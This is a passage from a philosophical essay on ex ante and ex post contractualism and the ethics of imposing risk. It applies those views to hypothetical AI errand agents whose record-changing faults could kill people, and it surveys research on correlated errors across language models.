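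Survey answers indicate what manufacturers could sell, but they can't establish what passengers could justify to pedestrians. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) doubts that companies would observe an ethical limit on how their cars distribute risk if it reduced profits, because companies typically base their decisions on what consumers want. Developers of errand agents have a similar incentive. Their customers notice when a check delays an errand, but they never hear how it protected other people, for example by helping an ambulance reach the right street.

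Antti Kauppinen takes a different approach in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2020), arguing that minimising harm is not always the right aim because one party may be liable to bear it. People become liable by voluntarily doing something that foreseeably creates danger when they had reasonable alternatives. Merely choosing to use a self-driving car typically makes someone liable to some degree, which is a reason to program the car to shift some risk from bystanders to its users.

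An errand agent can make its principal wait while it checks, but it can't shift a stranger's risk onto the principal the way a car can by swerving into a wall. If choosing to use an agent halved the weight of the principal's complaint about waiting, the limit on the check's burden would rise from 0.000018 to 0.000027 in a population where some people have no agent. The half is only an illustration, and Kauppinen's condition about reasonable alternatives also matters. A principal who could easily have gone to the records office in person is more clearly liable than one whose local office has closed its counter and accepts changes only from software.

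## 2018 to 2021: victims whose fate is fixed but unknown

Frick's test protects people once somebody knows that an act will harm them, but not unidentified people whose fate is already fixed when we choose. Rüger's case against Frick centres on these people. If he is right, ex ante contractualists let a person's protection depend on whether we happen to know who that person is.

### The vaccine with the lost test results

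Vaccine 3 in Frick's example was certain to fail a thousand children with a particular genotype, and we knew who they were. In Rüger's version, we have tested all one million children and found exactly a thousand with the genotype, but our computer system broke down before anyone saw the names, and we can't recover them.

As far as anyone can tell, each child now has the same prospects as with Vaccine 2, so an ex ante contractualist may use the vaccine whose results were lost. But if a technician restores the database, using that vaccine becomes wrong because a thousand children we can name would face certain death, even though neither the vaccine nor the children's bodies have changed.

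Frick discussed a vaccine whose victims we could identify with a very expensive test, though he did not discuss lost results. He thought we could give the vaccine without testing, because we could tell each child that it will very probably help them and that there are limits to what we must spend on finding out about their particular case. Rüger reasons that if we can be excused from testing because it is expensive, we must also be excused when it is impossible.

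He then adds another vaccine, which would fail a different thousand children, also unknown. The two vaccines are equally good, so we choose one at random, but before we give it to anyone, the technician recovers the names of the children it will fail. Rüger thinks we clearly should not switch to the other vaccine. A thousand children would still die, and we would have held a second lottery for the benefit of those who lost the first. On the ex ante view, however, we would have to switch, because each named child would gain about 10 and every other child would lose only about 0.01.

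### Twenty-six glass boxes

In Rüger's best-known example, which doesn't involve medicine, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. One hostage, Zeta, is in a box made of ordinary glass, and the other 25 are in boxes made of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at Zeta's box or at the other 25, and if you refuse, he will kill everyone. If he shoots at Zeta's box, she will die. If he shoots at the others, the heavy glass will divert the bullets, but the debris will permanently disfigure the people inside and leave each of them at 9.5 on the scale of 0 to 10.

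When you can see Zeta, ex ante and ex post contractualists agree that you should tell the villain to shoot at the heavy boxes, because she would otherwise lose 10 and nobody else would lose more than 0.5. Now suppose that the boxes are opaque and neither you nor the hostages know who is in the weak one. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being there.

| Where the villain shoots | Person in the weak box | Each of the other 25 | Expected value for each hostage |
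|---|---|---|---|
| At the 25 heavy boxes | 10 | 9.5 | (10 + 25 × 9.5) ÷ 26 = 9.52 |
| At the weak box | 0 | 10 | (0 + 25 × 10) ÷ 26 = 9.62 |

Shooting at the weak box gives every hostage a better prospect, so the ex ante Pareto principle requires you to let the villain kill whoever is in it. Rüger objects that this sacrifices one person to spare 25 others a fairly minor injury, the kind of trade contractualists set out to forbid. The verdict also depends on how many people are in the heavy boxes. With only ten, the expected values would be 9.55 for shooting at the heavy boxes and 9.09 for the weak one, so you would have to save the person in the weak box. The verdict changes once there are more than 20, because their losses of 0.5 each then add up to more than the 10 lost by the person in the weak box.

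An ex ante contractualist could accept this result. Every hostage would ask you to let the villain shoot at the weak box, and so would a guardian who cared about only one of them. This reasoning doesn't add one person's injury to another's, because the number of boxes matters only through its effect on each hostage's odds. The reply has some force, since anyone who overrules a unanimous request should be able to say for whose sake they are doing it. Rüger has to say that it is for the sake of the person in the weak box, who joined in the request only because they didn't know the weak box was theirs.

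Another answer is that the hostages don't all have a 1 in 26 chance of dying, because somebody is already in the weak box and shooting at it is certain to kill that person. Rüger points out that Frick can't use this answer. The children with the genotype already have it too, whether or not we can identify them, and Frick allows us to give them the vaccine when identifying them would cost too much.

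Frick's other arguments don't help either. He put the trapped miner first because the miner had the strongest claim, but here every hostage has the same claim. When comparing individuals led to too many deaths, he also let the total loss count separately, but the hostages' total well-being is higher if the villain kills one person (250) than if he injures 25 (247.5).

The Decomposition Test does not help, although the reasoning behind it seems to apply. We could reject the medical lottery before the draw because we knew the experiment would be wrong whoever was chosen. Likewise, you know that you would want to save the person in the weak box, whoever it turned out to be. But you do not learn who it is at any step of the villain's plan before he shoots, so no step fails the test.

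### Dust and Wheel

Steuwer defends the answer that Frick couldn't give, that a person who is already certain to die has a full-strength complaint even if nobody can identify them. On this view, if chance has yet to determine who will die, each person's complaint should still be discounted by how unlikely they are to be the victim.

Two cases from the philosopher Michael Otsuka show the difference. In both, a comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the United States, and the government has two ways to stop it. One would release a hazard over Florida that costs a man called Bob Johnson a leg. The other would kill exactly one of California's forty million residents:

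- In Dust, the government releases a cloud over California. One resident has a genetic predisposition that makes the dust fatal, and nobody knows who it is.
- In Wheel, a gigantic roulette wheel in the sky drops a ball that kills one resident. The wheel is truly random, so nothing that exists beforehand determines whom the ball will hit.

As far as anyone knows, each Californian has a 1 in 40 million chance of dying in either case, an expected loss of 0.00000025, which is far less than the loss of a leg. Someone who discounts complaints by the probability of harm, given what we know, would therefore choose California in both cases. Otsuka would choose Florida in both. Steuwer would choose Florida in Dust but allow the government to choose California in Wheel.

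The reason lies in how we can describe the victims. "The Californian with the genetic predisposition" refers to the same person whatever the government does and however things turn out. Philosophers call such a description a rigid designator. Here it picks out an existing person whom the dust is certain to kill. "The Californian whom the ball will hit" refers to different people in different possible futures, so at the time of the decision the wheel is not certain to kill any particular person. Steuwer calls this view objective ex ante contractualism, because it discounts a harm only by the objective chance that it will happen. On this view, our uncertainty about what is already settled does not reduce anyone's complaint.

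Steuwer imagines the president explaining the decision to the victim. The president could speak to Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara by name, or to the Californian with the genetic predisposition, whoever that is. Either way, the president is addressing one person about that person's situation, and knowing the person's name and date of birth adds nothing to the complaint. But in Wheel, a president speaking to "the Californian who is going to die" would be addressing no particular person until the ball falls. If we owe justification to separate persons, Steuwer argues, we can't owe it to a compound of different people in different possible futures.

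Thinking of people by name can hide a conflict between them. Suppose a doctor has two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease X and the other disease Y, but the doctor doesn't know which has which and must give both the same treatment. If the doctor thinks of them by name, each has an even chance of either disease, so their interests seem the same. If the doctor thinks of them as "the patient with X" and "the patient with Y", any treatment clearly favours one at the other's expense. Steuwer thinks the doctor should take that conflict into account.

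The government can also offer a justification to the victim of the wheel. None of us may let a stranger lose a leg just to avoid a 1 in 40 million chance of our own death. For instance, we have to call an ambulance for Bob even if there is a tiny chance that it will skid and kill us. If the victim would not have been allowed to put their own safety first, they can't complain that the government, which had no special reason to favour them, didn't do so either.

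### Luckless people and doomed people

Steuwer believes that a real chance of escape matters morally. Suppose we give a scarce medicine to whoever has the earliest birthday in the year. The losers could never have won, even if nobody knows anyone's birthday and the choice looks like a fair lottery. The same concern applies to a variant of the air base story, in which the pilots take off without knowing which planes carry too much weight to return. Each pilot thinks the chance of dying is 50 per cent, compared with 75 per cent on the ordinary missions, but Steuwer finds the plan just as objectionable as when the pilots know who will die.

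Steuwer replies to Frick's argument from the single child by drawing on Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, who had argued that consent counts for less when people would give it only because they lack information. If a child's genes make a vaccine certain to fail that child, a guardian who knew all the facts would refuse it. But if a random mutation determines whom the vaccine harms, even a guardian who knew everything knowable beforehand would accept it. Steuwer therefore accepts Frick's argument for random harms but rejects it for harms that come from the children's genes.

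Two vaccines that kill the same number of people can then differ morally because they kill through different biological mechanisms. Steuwer accepts this, and admits that we often don't know for certain which mechanism is at work. A health ministry might have to study how a side effect arises before it could judge a vaccine, even if it already knew the exact death rate.

The view also permits some disturbing trades. If the roulette wheel dropped ten balls, each Californian would still have only a 1 in 4 million chance of dying, so the government could save Bob's leg even though ten people would die. Steuwer replies that our reactions to such cases are inconsistent. Most people would vaccinate everyone in California against a disease that causes a two-month limp, even if the vaccine killed ten of them at random. A contractualist would also save Bob's leg rather than spare everyone the limp.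 Anyone who accepts both judgments but would sacrifice Bob's leg to prevent ten random deaths has circular preferences, which Steuwer avoids by saving the leg. Like Frick, though, Steuwer allows that we may depart from the contractualist answer when enough lives are at stake.

### If everything is already fixed

Objective ex ante contractualists need real chances, which may not exist. If the past and the laws of nature determine everything, they determine where the ball will land, and the victim in Wheel is as doomed as the victim in Dust. Every foreseeable victim would then have a full-strength complaint, so Jeb could stop the flights over his farm after all. Rüger doubts that physical chances exist and thinks that having to assume them makes a moral theory much less attractive.

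Steuwer answers that whether an event is a matter of chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. Suppose a coin lands heads if you toss it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons, and tails if you use slightly more. You can choose to toss the coin but not to apply exactly that force, and nothing about people and coins, described in ordinary terms, settles how it will land. The even chance is therefore a fact about the choice you have. Once the coin is lying under your hand, "fifty-fifty" describes only your ignorance. Steuwer adds that sciences use probabilities to explain events such as the melting of an ice cube, which our ignorance couldn't explain.

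On this account, most road and air accidents are matters of chance, so Steuwer can permit driving and flying. A fatal allergy is different because it is already in the victim's body.

The distinction is harder to draw for software, which Steuwer does not discuss. Programs often produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value called a seed. Suppose an agent uses such a number to decide which of two records to change first, and the order determines which of two strangers it harms. To the principal this is pure chance, but a developer who can read the seed could work out who the victim will be. If chance depends on what the person deciding can observe and choose, the same stranger could be luckless from the principal's position and doomed from the developer's. The strength of the stranger's complaint would again depend on someone else's information, which the objective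 view was supposed to prevent.

### Repairing the ex post view

Ex post contractualists never had trouble with the lost results or the glass boxes, because they look for the worst-off victim whether or not we know who that is. But their view seemed to forbid too much. Suikkanen tries to solve this problem by adding a second ground for complaint. In an example he takes from Lenman, Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith. Smith can complain about having been put at risk even if the gun doesn't fire. If it does, Smith can also complain about being killed. Both complaints belong to Smith, so a contractualist may add them together.

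The addition can change the choice between Frick's first two vaccines. A child whose leg is paralysed by Vaccine 1 can object both to the paralysis and to living under a rule that made it certain. A child who dies under Vaccine 2 can object to dying, but the rule exposed that child to only a 1 in 1,000 risk. Suikkanen gives no formula, so suppose for illustration that a risk counts *k* times as much as the expected loss. The paralysed child's complaint is then 2 + 2*k*, and the dead child's is 8 + 0.008*k*. If *k* is more than about 3, the paralysed child has the stronger complaint and we should choose Vaccine 2, which the basic ex post view forbade.

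The drawback is that *k* could be anything. Suikkanen treats this as an advantage, because some version of his view will give the right verdicts about risky policies, whatever they turn out to be. But it also means we can't use the view to work out which verdicts are right. We have to decide first how protective we want to be and then choose the weights to match.

This choice makes a large difference in the errand example. A principal who must live under NO RISK has a complaint of 0.001 + 0.001*k*, while a person who dies under FAST has a complaint of about 10 + 0.00001*k*. FAST is therefore permissible only if *k* is more than about 10,000, which is thousands of times the value required in the vaccine case.

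A weight that large would make the medical lottery hard to reject. A patient who dies because there was no research has a complaint of 10 + 0.001*k*, since 1 in 10,000 people would die that way each year. A person who dies in the experiments has a complaint of 10 + 0.00001*k*, plus a further complaint about the violation of their autonomy, which Suikkanen relies on to condemn forced experiments. If *k* is 3, the autonomy complaint needs almost no weight, but if *k* is 10,000, it must count for about as much as a second death. Someone who wants the view to permit quick errands must therefore accept that seizing a person is about as bad for them as killing them.

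Sune Holm's *The Luckless and the Doomed* distinguishes a wrong action from a wrong decision. Holm suggests that if a doctor gives one child, Clara, the risky vaccine and she dies, an ex post contractualist can call the action wrong because of her death, even though the doctor had no reason to decide differently. With a million children, we know that somebody will die, so the decision is wrong as well. Frick's argument moved from one child to a million by assuming that giving Clara the vaccine is right however it turns out, which Holm sees no need to grant.

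Frick had also asked why an unlucky child's complaint should be stronger because somebody else would have died if that child had not. Holm replies that when the outcomes are independent, nobody else would have died in that child's place.

Holm's version of ex post contractualism can permit a doctor to treat a single patient at some risk. Suikkanen reports that it can also permit aviation and similar activities, because they save lives as well as take them. But it implies that doctors who decide well will sometimes act wrongly. Holm also expects ex post contractualists to reject Frick's verdict on a vaccine that kills some people but protects the rest from something that isn't fatal. Risks that people take for convenience remain forbidden whenever we know they will kill someone.

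Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, proposes a simpler rule. We estimate the expected strength of the strongest complaint against each option, and choose the option where this is lowest. In the opaque boxes case, somebody is certain to have a complaint of 10 if the villain shoots at the weak box, and nobody can have one above 0.5 if he shoots at the others. Under this rule, you should therefore save the person in the weak box whether or not you can see who it is.

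The rule also covers deaths that are merely possible, for which the older ex post view had no clear answer. In a village of a hundred people, FAST has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing somebody in a given year, so the strongest complaint against it has an expected strength of 0.001. A principal's complaint against NO RISK is also 0.001. A smaller village could therefore allow FAST, but a larger one could not, and in a country of ten million the expected complaint is practically 10. Steuwer criticised this dependence on population size in the example of the Californian counties. The debate is still open, and Rüger's survey *Contractualism and Risk* (2025) presents ex ante and ex post contractualism as the two main opposing positions, with the main objections to each.

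### Ten flawed records

All of these views can be applied to a variant of the errand example, although none of their defenders was writing about software. Suppose the danger comes from flawed records rather than from agents' occasional slips. Each year, ten of the ten million people have a flaw in their records, such as an old duplicate entry. If an agent changes one of these records without the check, the ambulance will go to the wrong address and the person will die. Nobody knows who these ten people are, but under FAST an agent will change all of their records during the year.

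Each person's risk still looks like one in a million, and ten people still die. On Frick's view, FAST is therefore still better than NO RISK.

For Steuwer, the case is now very different, because "a person with a flawed record" already describes ten people, each with a complaint of 10. Even CAREFUL is hard to justify to them. If the check has a 10 per cent chance of missing each flaw, each of the ten has a complaint of 1, which is a thousand times what any principal would lose under NO RISK. The agents could change records only if the check missed fewer than about one flaw in ten thousand.

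| View | Chance slips | Ten flawed records, names unknown | Ten flawed records, names known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante (Frick) | FAST permitted | FAST permitted | FAST forbidden |
| Objective ex ante (Steuwer) | FAST permitted | FAST forbidden | FAST forbidden |
| Basic ex post | FAST forbidden | FAST forbidden | FAST forbidden |
| Expected strongest complaint (Rüger) | FAST forbidden | FAST forbidden | FAST forbidden |
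| Harm plus risk (Suikkanen) | Permitted only if *k* is above about 10,000 | The same, if we measure risk across the whole population | FAST forbidden |
| Wrong decisions and wrong actions (Holm) | FAST forbidden | FAST forbidden | FAST forbidden |

These verdicts compare FAST with NO RISK and assume that everyone has an agent. For the chance slips, they also assume that Steuwer would count an agent's occasional mistake as a matter of chance, like a car accident.

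Suikkanen's verdict on the unknown ten depends on how we measure their risk. He mostly measures risk by how often a harm strikes members of the general population, which here is one person in a million. If we treated people with flawed records as a separate group, each would face certain death, and FAST would be wrong whatever the value of *k*. He treats children known to be doomed as facing a more serious risk than children who are merely unlucky, but it isn't clear which measure he would use when nobody knows who is doomed.

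### When an agent can search the records

Unlike a rare genotype, a flaw in a record is something software may be able to find. If the agents could search the register once a year, find all ten flawed records and leave them for a person to correct, everyone else's errands would be as quick as before and the ten people would lose very little.

The views now differ mainly in how much searching they require. On Frick's view, the agents must search if the burden on each principal is less than the expected loss the search saves each person, which is 0.00001, or about 42 minutes of healthy life a year. On Steuwer's view and the basic ex post view, ten people have a complaint of 10 against changing the records without a search. The agents must therefore search even if the burden is a hundred times Frick's limit, and if the search would use up the whole yearly gain of 0.001, they should leave the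 records alone. When a search takes almost no resources, as a simple database query might, all these views require it. Frick's excuse for not testing the children was that the test was too expensive, and a developer can't use that excuse for such a query.

A partial search also changes people's complaints on Frick's view. If a query shows that the ten victims are among 1,000 people with duplicate entries, each of those people has a 1 in 100 chance of dying. Each person's complaint rises from 0.00001 to 0.1, a hundred times what a principal would lose by going without quick errands for a year. The complaints already outweigh that loss once the search has narrowed the ten down to fewer than about 100,000 people. For Steuwer, narrowing the group makes it easier to protect the people who had a full complaint from the beginning, but it doesn't strengthen anyone's complaint.

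Developers could also face the same choice as Rüger's technician. Suppose a search reveals which ten people the current version of an agent will kill, and the developer can't keep the agents away from their records. The developer could release a different version, which would kill ten other people whom nobody can yet identify. On a strict ex ante view the developer should do so, because the strongest complaint would fall from 10 to about 0.00001. The developer could repeat this every time somebody discovered the names, but ten people would still die each year.

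Frick could reply that the developer should search again before releasing the new version, which is a good reply when searching is easy. When searching is impossible, he has to recommend the new version. Rüger and Steuwer would both say that replacing ten known victims with ten unknown ones is no improvement, and the developer seems to have no justification to offer the second ten that it couldn't have offered the first.

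## Independent accidents and faults shared by many agents

Ex post contractualists could easily condemn FAST because it was almost certain to kill someone. With safer agents, it might be uncertain whether anyone would die, so ex post contractualists have to decide how much weight to give a complaint that might never arise. The usual answer works fairly well when accidents are independent, but badly when a single fault affects all the agents at once.

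### Forty million guns

In one of Otsuka's comet cases, which Steuwer calls Guns, the government can shoot down the comet with an automated weapon, but the weapon also points a gun at each of California's forty million residents. Each gun has a 1 in 40 million chance of firing, independently of the others. Every resident faces the same risk as in Wheel, another of the comet cases, where the falling ball was certain to kill exactly one person. In Guns, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one person dies, a 26 per cent chance that at least two die and an 8 per cent chance that at least three die.

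Ex post contractualists could count a victim's complaint only when it is certain that there will be a victim. Steuwer objects that this makes too much depend on freak events. Suppose a coin toss will benefit either Ann or Ben and hurt the other, and that both have good reason to want the toss. Since one of them is certain to get hurt, the ex post view may forbid it. But if the coin could land on its edge, leaving nobody hurt, the harm is no longer certain and the view would have to allow the toss, although nothing important has changed.

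A better proposal is to discount the complaint of whoever turns out to be worst off. For each possible outcome, we rank the Californians from worst off to best off, so the worst-off person might be Ann in one outcome and Ben in another. We then reduce the complaint of "the worst-off Californian" by the chance that even this person escapes harm. If death counts as 10, the worst-off Californian's complaint in Guns is 6.3, the second worst-off's is 2.6, and the third's is 0.8. If Bob Johnson's complaint about losing his leg counts as 2, the worst-off Californian's complaint still outweighs it, and the government should let the hazard loose over Florida. Rüger's rule of estimating the expected strength of the strongest complaint also gives 6.3.

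Victor Tadros thinks it is an improvement that Guns might kill nobody. He compares an option that will certainly kill one person with another that has a 75 per cent chance of killing at least one person, including a 25 per cent chance of killing two. Both can be expected to cause one death. Tadros would choose the second, because he thinks we have a special reason to avoid a situation in which harm is certain. He also denies that two deaths are twice as hard to justify as one, because no single person suffers a double loss.

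Steuwer replies that this gives the second victim too little weight, because death is just as bad for the second person as it would have been if nobody else had died. The possibility of two deaths should therefore cancel out the possibility of none, and an ex post contractualist should find Guns and Wheel equally hard to justify. That sounds right, but the discounted complaint of the worst-off person is 6.3 in Guns and 10 in Wheel. To make the two cases equal, we would have to add the complaints of the second worst-off person, the third and so on, which contractualists are not supposed to do.

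### When is a death foreseeable?

Endörfer counts the victim's complaint in full if the harm is foreseeable, and lets ex post contractualists discount it if it is not. But his two tests of foreseeability are not equivalent. One is that each of *n* people faces a risk of about 1 in *n*, and the other is that it is nearly certain that at least one person will be harmed.

If each of *n* people independently has a 1 in *n* chance of dying, the chance that everybody survives is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent for any large *n*. The chance of at least one death is therefore about 63 per cent, as in Guns, and few people would call that near certainty. The expected number of deaths has to be about 4.6 for the chance of at least one death to reach 99 per cent.

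Over a single year, CAREFUL passes only the first test. The victim's complaint is 10 under that test, but we should discount it to 6.3 under the second. The difference matters little in practice, since either figure is thousands of times larger than what any principal would lose under NO RISK. The threshold matters much more to someone who would ignore the complaint when the threshold isn't met. CAREFUL could then be permissible when judged over one year but impermissible over five.

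Discounting avoids such a jump but allows very little risk. A principal loses 0.001 a year under NO RISK, so FAST is permissible only if 10 times the chance of any death is less than 0.001. The yearly chance that anyone among the ten million dies must therefore be below 1 in 10,000. If accidents are independent, each person's risk must be below about 1 in 100 billion, so agents would have to be 100,000 times safer than under FAST and at least 10,000 times safer than under CAREFUL. Few human activities on that scale could meet such a standard, so an ex post contractualist who adopts discounting still faces the charge of forbidding too much.

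### One fault in every agent

Now suppose that the agents make no isolated mistakes but all share the same fault. The fault does nothing unless the address register changes its format in a particular way, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. If it happens, the agents corrupt so many entries that 10,000 people die before anybody can restore the register. Nobody can tell beforehand who would die.

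The expected number of deaths is still ten a year, and each person still has a one in a million chance of dying (1/1,000 × 10,000/10,000,000). Nobody's prospects have changed, so an ex ante contractualist is indifferent between the shared fault and the independent accidents.

An ex post contractualist who discounts complaints should strongly prefer the shared fault to independent accidents. The worst-off person's discounted complaint was almost 10 with independent accidents, but it is only 0.01 with the shared fault, because there is a 99.9 per cent chance that even the worst-off person survives. An ex post contractualist of this kind should even prefer the shared fault to CAREFUL with independent accidents, where the worst-off person's complaint is 6.3, although CAREFUL is expected to kill only one person a year.

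We can go further by making the disaster larger and rarer. In every row of this table, each person's yearly risk is one in a million and the expected number of deaths is ten:

| How people die | Chance of any death in a year | Worst-off person's discounted complaint | FAST compared with NO RISK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents | 99.995% | Almost 10 | Forbidden |
| A fault that would kill 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | Forbidden |
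| A fault that would kill 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | Permitted |
| A fault that would kill all 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | Permitted |

The fault that would kill 10,000 people is still impermissible, because 0.01 is ten times what a principal would lose under NO RISK. But a developer could make FAST permissible without making anybody safer, by arranging for the agents to fail all together or not at all. A longer period doesn't remove the problem. Over eighty years, the fault that would kill a million people has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of doing so. The worst-off person's complaint is then 0.008, while each principal would lose 0.08 by going without quick errands.

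Steuwer has a similar case called Gas, though it isn't about software. To stop the comet, the government can release a gas that has a 1 in 40 million chance of turning toxic and killing everyone in California. The expected number of deaths is one, as in Wheel and Guns. But all Californians will share the same fate, so the worst-off person's complaint is no stronger than anyone else's, and each is based on only a 1 in 40 million chance of death. The government must then release the gas to save Bob's leg.

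One could answer by multiplying the strength of the complaint in Gas by the number of people who share it. But if we do the same for principals, ex post contractualists would be doing the cost-benefit analysis that Fried said they couldn't avoid. The ten million who want quick errands would have a combined complaint of 10,000, while the 10,000 possible victims of the shared fault would have a combined complaint of only 100. FAST would then be permissible, and so would leaving Jones in the transmitter room if enough people are watching the match.

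Perhaps we may add up small risks of death but not small annoyances, since death is serious even when it is unlikely. Steuwer points out that ex ante contractualists could say the same, so this gives us no reason to prefer the ex post view. It is also doubtful that the two kinds of complaint are so different. Suppose that missing fifteen minutes of football is as bad for one person as a 1 in 40 million risk of death. Surely we should let a million people watch the match rather than spare one person that risk. But if the viewers' complaints can add up here, enough of them could outweigh the many small risks in Gas, although no number of them outweighs Jones's agony. We would again be protecting people we can't identify less, as ex post contractualists accuse their opponents of doing.

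Each person's risk from the shared fault is ten times the 1 in *n* in Endörfer's test. If that makes the deaths foreseeable, a victim's complaint counts in full and the shared fault is as bad as the independent accidents. But there is a 99.9 per cent chance that there will be no victim, so counting the complaint in full is closer to a judgement about the average number of deaths than to one about how things will turn out.

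The ex ante view's indifference is easier to accept partly because it holds only if the disaster affects nobody except those it kills. Ten thousand deaths at once would overwhelm hospitals and devastate whole neighbourhoods. If the disaster took the equivalent of one month of healthy life from each survivor, it would double everybody's expected loss, and ex ante contractualists would prefer the independent accidents. But they can't say that a disaster is worse simply because the deaths happen together. Letting the total loss of life count separately, as Frick does, wouldn't change this, because the expected total is the same in both cases.

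### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The shared fault is in one company's software. Recent studies suggest that different models fail together much more often than we might hope, so even if ten companies supplied the agents, a change in the register that made one company's model fail might also make some of the other nine fail.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but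 more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone.

Random guessing is a weak comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but the agreement can still do harm. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but on some of these the others outvoted it.

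To estimate the risk of a disaster that affects every company's agents, we need to know how often all the models fail together. We can't work this out from how often each pair fails together. Suppose three models answer four questions. All three fail the first question, and each fails a different one of the other three alone. Each model then fails two questions, and each pair fails one together. Now suppose instead that no model fails the first question, and a different pair fails each of the other three. Each model still fails two questions and each pair still fails one together, but the three never all fail together.

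Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failure directly by giving the same 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent, while statistical models based on how often pairs failed together predicted only about 2 per cent. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. The pool also included small, weak models, which makes the result more striking, because one strong model solving a problem would have prevented a joint failure. On programming tasks, the joint failure rate was 7.9 per cent.

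Having agents write software separately doesn't make their failures independent either. In *N-version programming*, an old method, separate teams write the same program in the hope that they won't all make the same mistake. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tried this with AI agents writing in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages for which the study could calculate a correlation, 81 had exactly the same pattern of failures. Identical failures were also common between programs by different agents, although many pairs differed.

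These results matter for CAREFUL too, because a developer might have a second agent make the check. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well models understood their teammates in the card game Hanabi, and found that some situations were hard for every copy of a model. This shared difficulty alone predicted that copies would fail together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as if their errors were independent. Using different models removes the additional errors specific to one model, but not the shared difficulty. If the agent and its checker in the errand example failed together even 3.8 times as often, the low end of that range, a checker that seemed to miss 10 per cent of fatal mistakes would actually miss 38 per cent, and CAREFUL would leave 3.8 deaths a year instead of one. Review by several agents can still help. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that it cut security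 flaws in code by up to half overall, but that certain kinds of flaw became more common with each round, and that these were often the same kinds across different models.

None of these studies measured deaths, and models may not share rare, dangerous faults as much as they share wrong answers on a test. But given the results, it is unsafe to assume that agents from different companies will fail independently. The results also point to a serious problem with discounting the worst-off person's complaint. If models become more alike, so that people die in rare disasters instead of separate accidents, the discounted complaint gets weaker even though nobody is any safer.

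### Collective due care

No single principal causes much of this danger, and perhaps no single company does. James's 2017 article *The Distinctive Significance of Systemic Risk* addresses this kind of problem. A review of it in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, cites the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. He observed that accident law came from a time of isolated wrongs such as assaults and slanders, but that the courts of the 1890s mainly handled cases involving railways, factories and similar businesses.

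Systemic risks arise when many people's actions interact to create a danger, though no action is wrong in itself and each contributes negligibly to the danger. On James's account, people who take part in such a system share a responsibility to take due care of those it endangers. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017), a reply to James, explains that he requires reasonably available precautions that make the system a good prospect for each person at risk. If nobody takes these precautions, the system wrongs people by exposing them to the danger, even if no individual did anything wrong and the harm never happens.

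The ex ante view explains better than the ex post view what is wrong with leaving the shared fault in place. The fault kills nobody in 999 years out of 1,000. But if a cheap precaution could have removed it, ten million people had a complaint in each of those years, because they were in more danger than necessary. Each complaint is small, but it only has to outweigh the cost of the precaution, not a life.

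James was not writing about AI agents, and it isn't obvious who should hold this responsibility for them. As with independent accidents, developers can do more about the danger than principals can. If several companies build agents on a model licensed from one supplier, the supplier is better placed than any of them to find a fault they share. But a supplier sees only its own model, while the organisation that runs the address register sees every change, whichever agent made it. That organisation could keep old entries for a year and stop accepting changes when an unusual number arrive in an hour. If that limited the disaster to 100 deaths, each person's risk would fall from one in a million to one in 100 million.

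Somebody also has to look for shared faults before they cause harm, because experience gives little warning of them. Independent accidents under FAST would kill about ten people in the first year, and an attentive developer could investigate them. The shared fault has a 99 per cent chance of killing nobody in ten years, so a developer could have a perfect safety record even though the danger had not fallen. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's summary, a paper by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Marc Lipsitch and Nicholas Evans argues that society may invest too little in preventing large, unlikely catastrophes compared with smaller, more frequent losses, partly because low probabilities are hard to estimate.

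A public authority could require companies to run their agents on the same unusual records and share the results. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers can overstate how diverse a group of models is, and recommends comparing how the models behave, so counting the companies would not be enough. Each company might test its own agents conscientiously and still miss a fault that all the companies' agents share. If no authority arranges the joint tests, the companies and the register's operator would have to arrange them together, and none could excuse itself by saying that its own agents were only a small part of the danger.

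## 2015 to 2026: what is owed to the person who is harmed

Even if every developer and register operator takes due care, AI agents' errands will still harm some people. Rahul Kumar considered what we owe them in "Risking and Wronging" (2015). He held that we can justify air travel to Jeb, the Amish farmer under the flight path, if airlines take due care and anyone hit by debris has "a claim to compensation" (quoted in Endörfer).

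"Compensation" here means whatever benefit, usually money, we owe to a person injured by a risky practice, even if everyone acted permissibly. Kumar doesn't mean that the airline has wronged Jeb, because on the ex ante view an airline wrongs nobody by operating a permitted flight.

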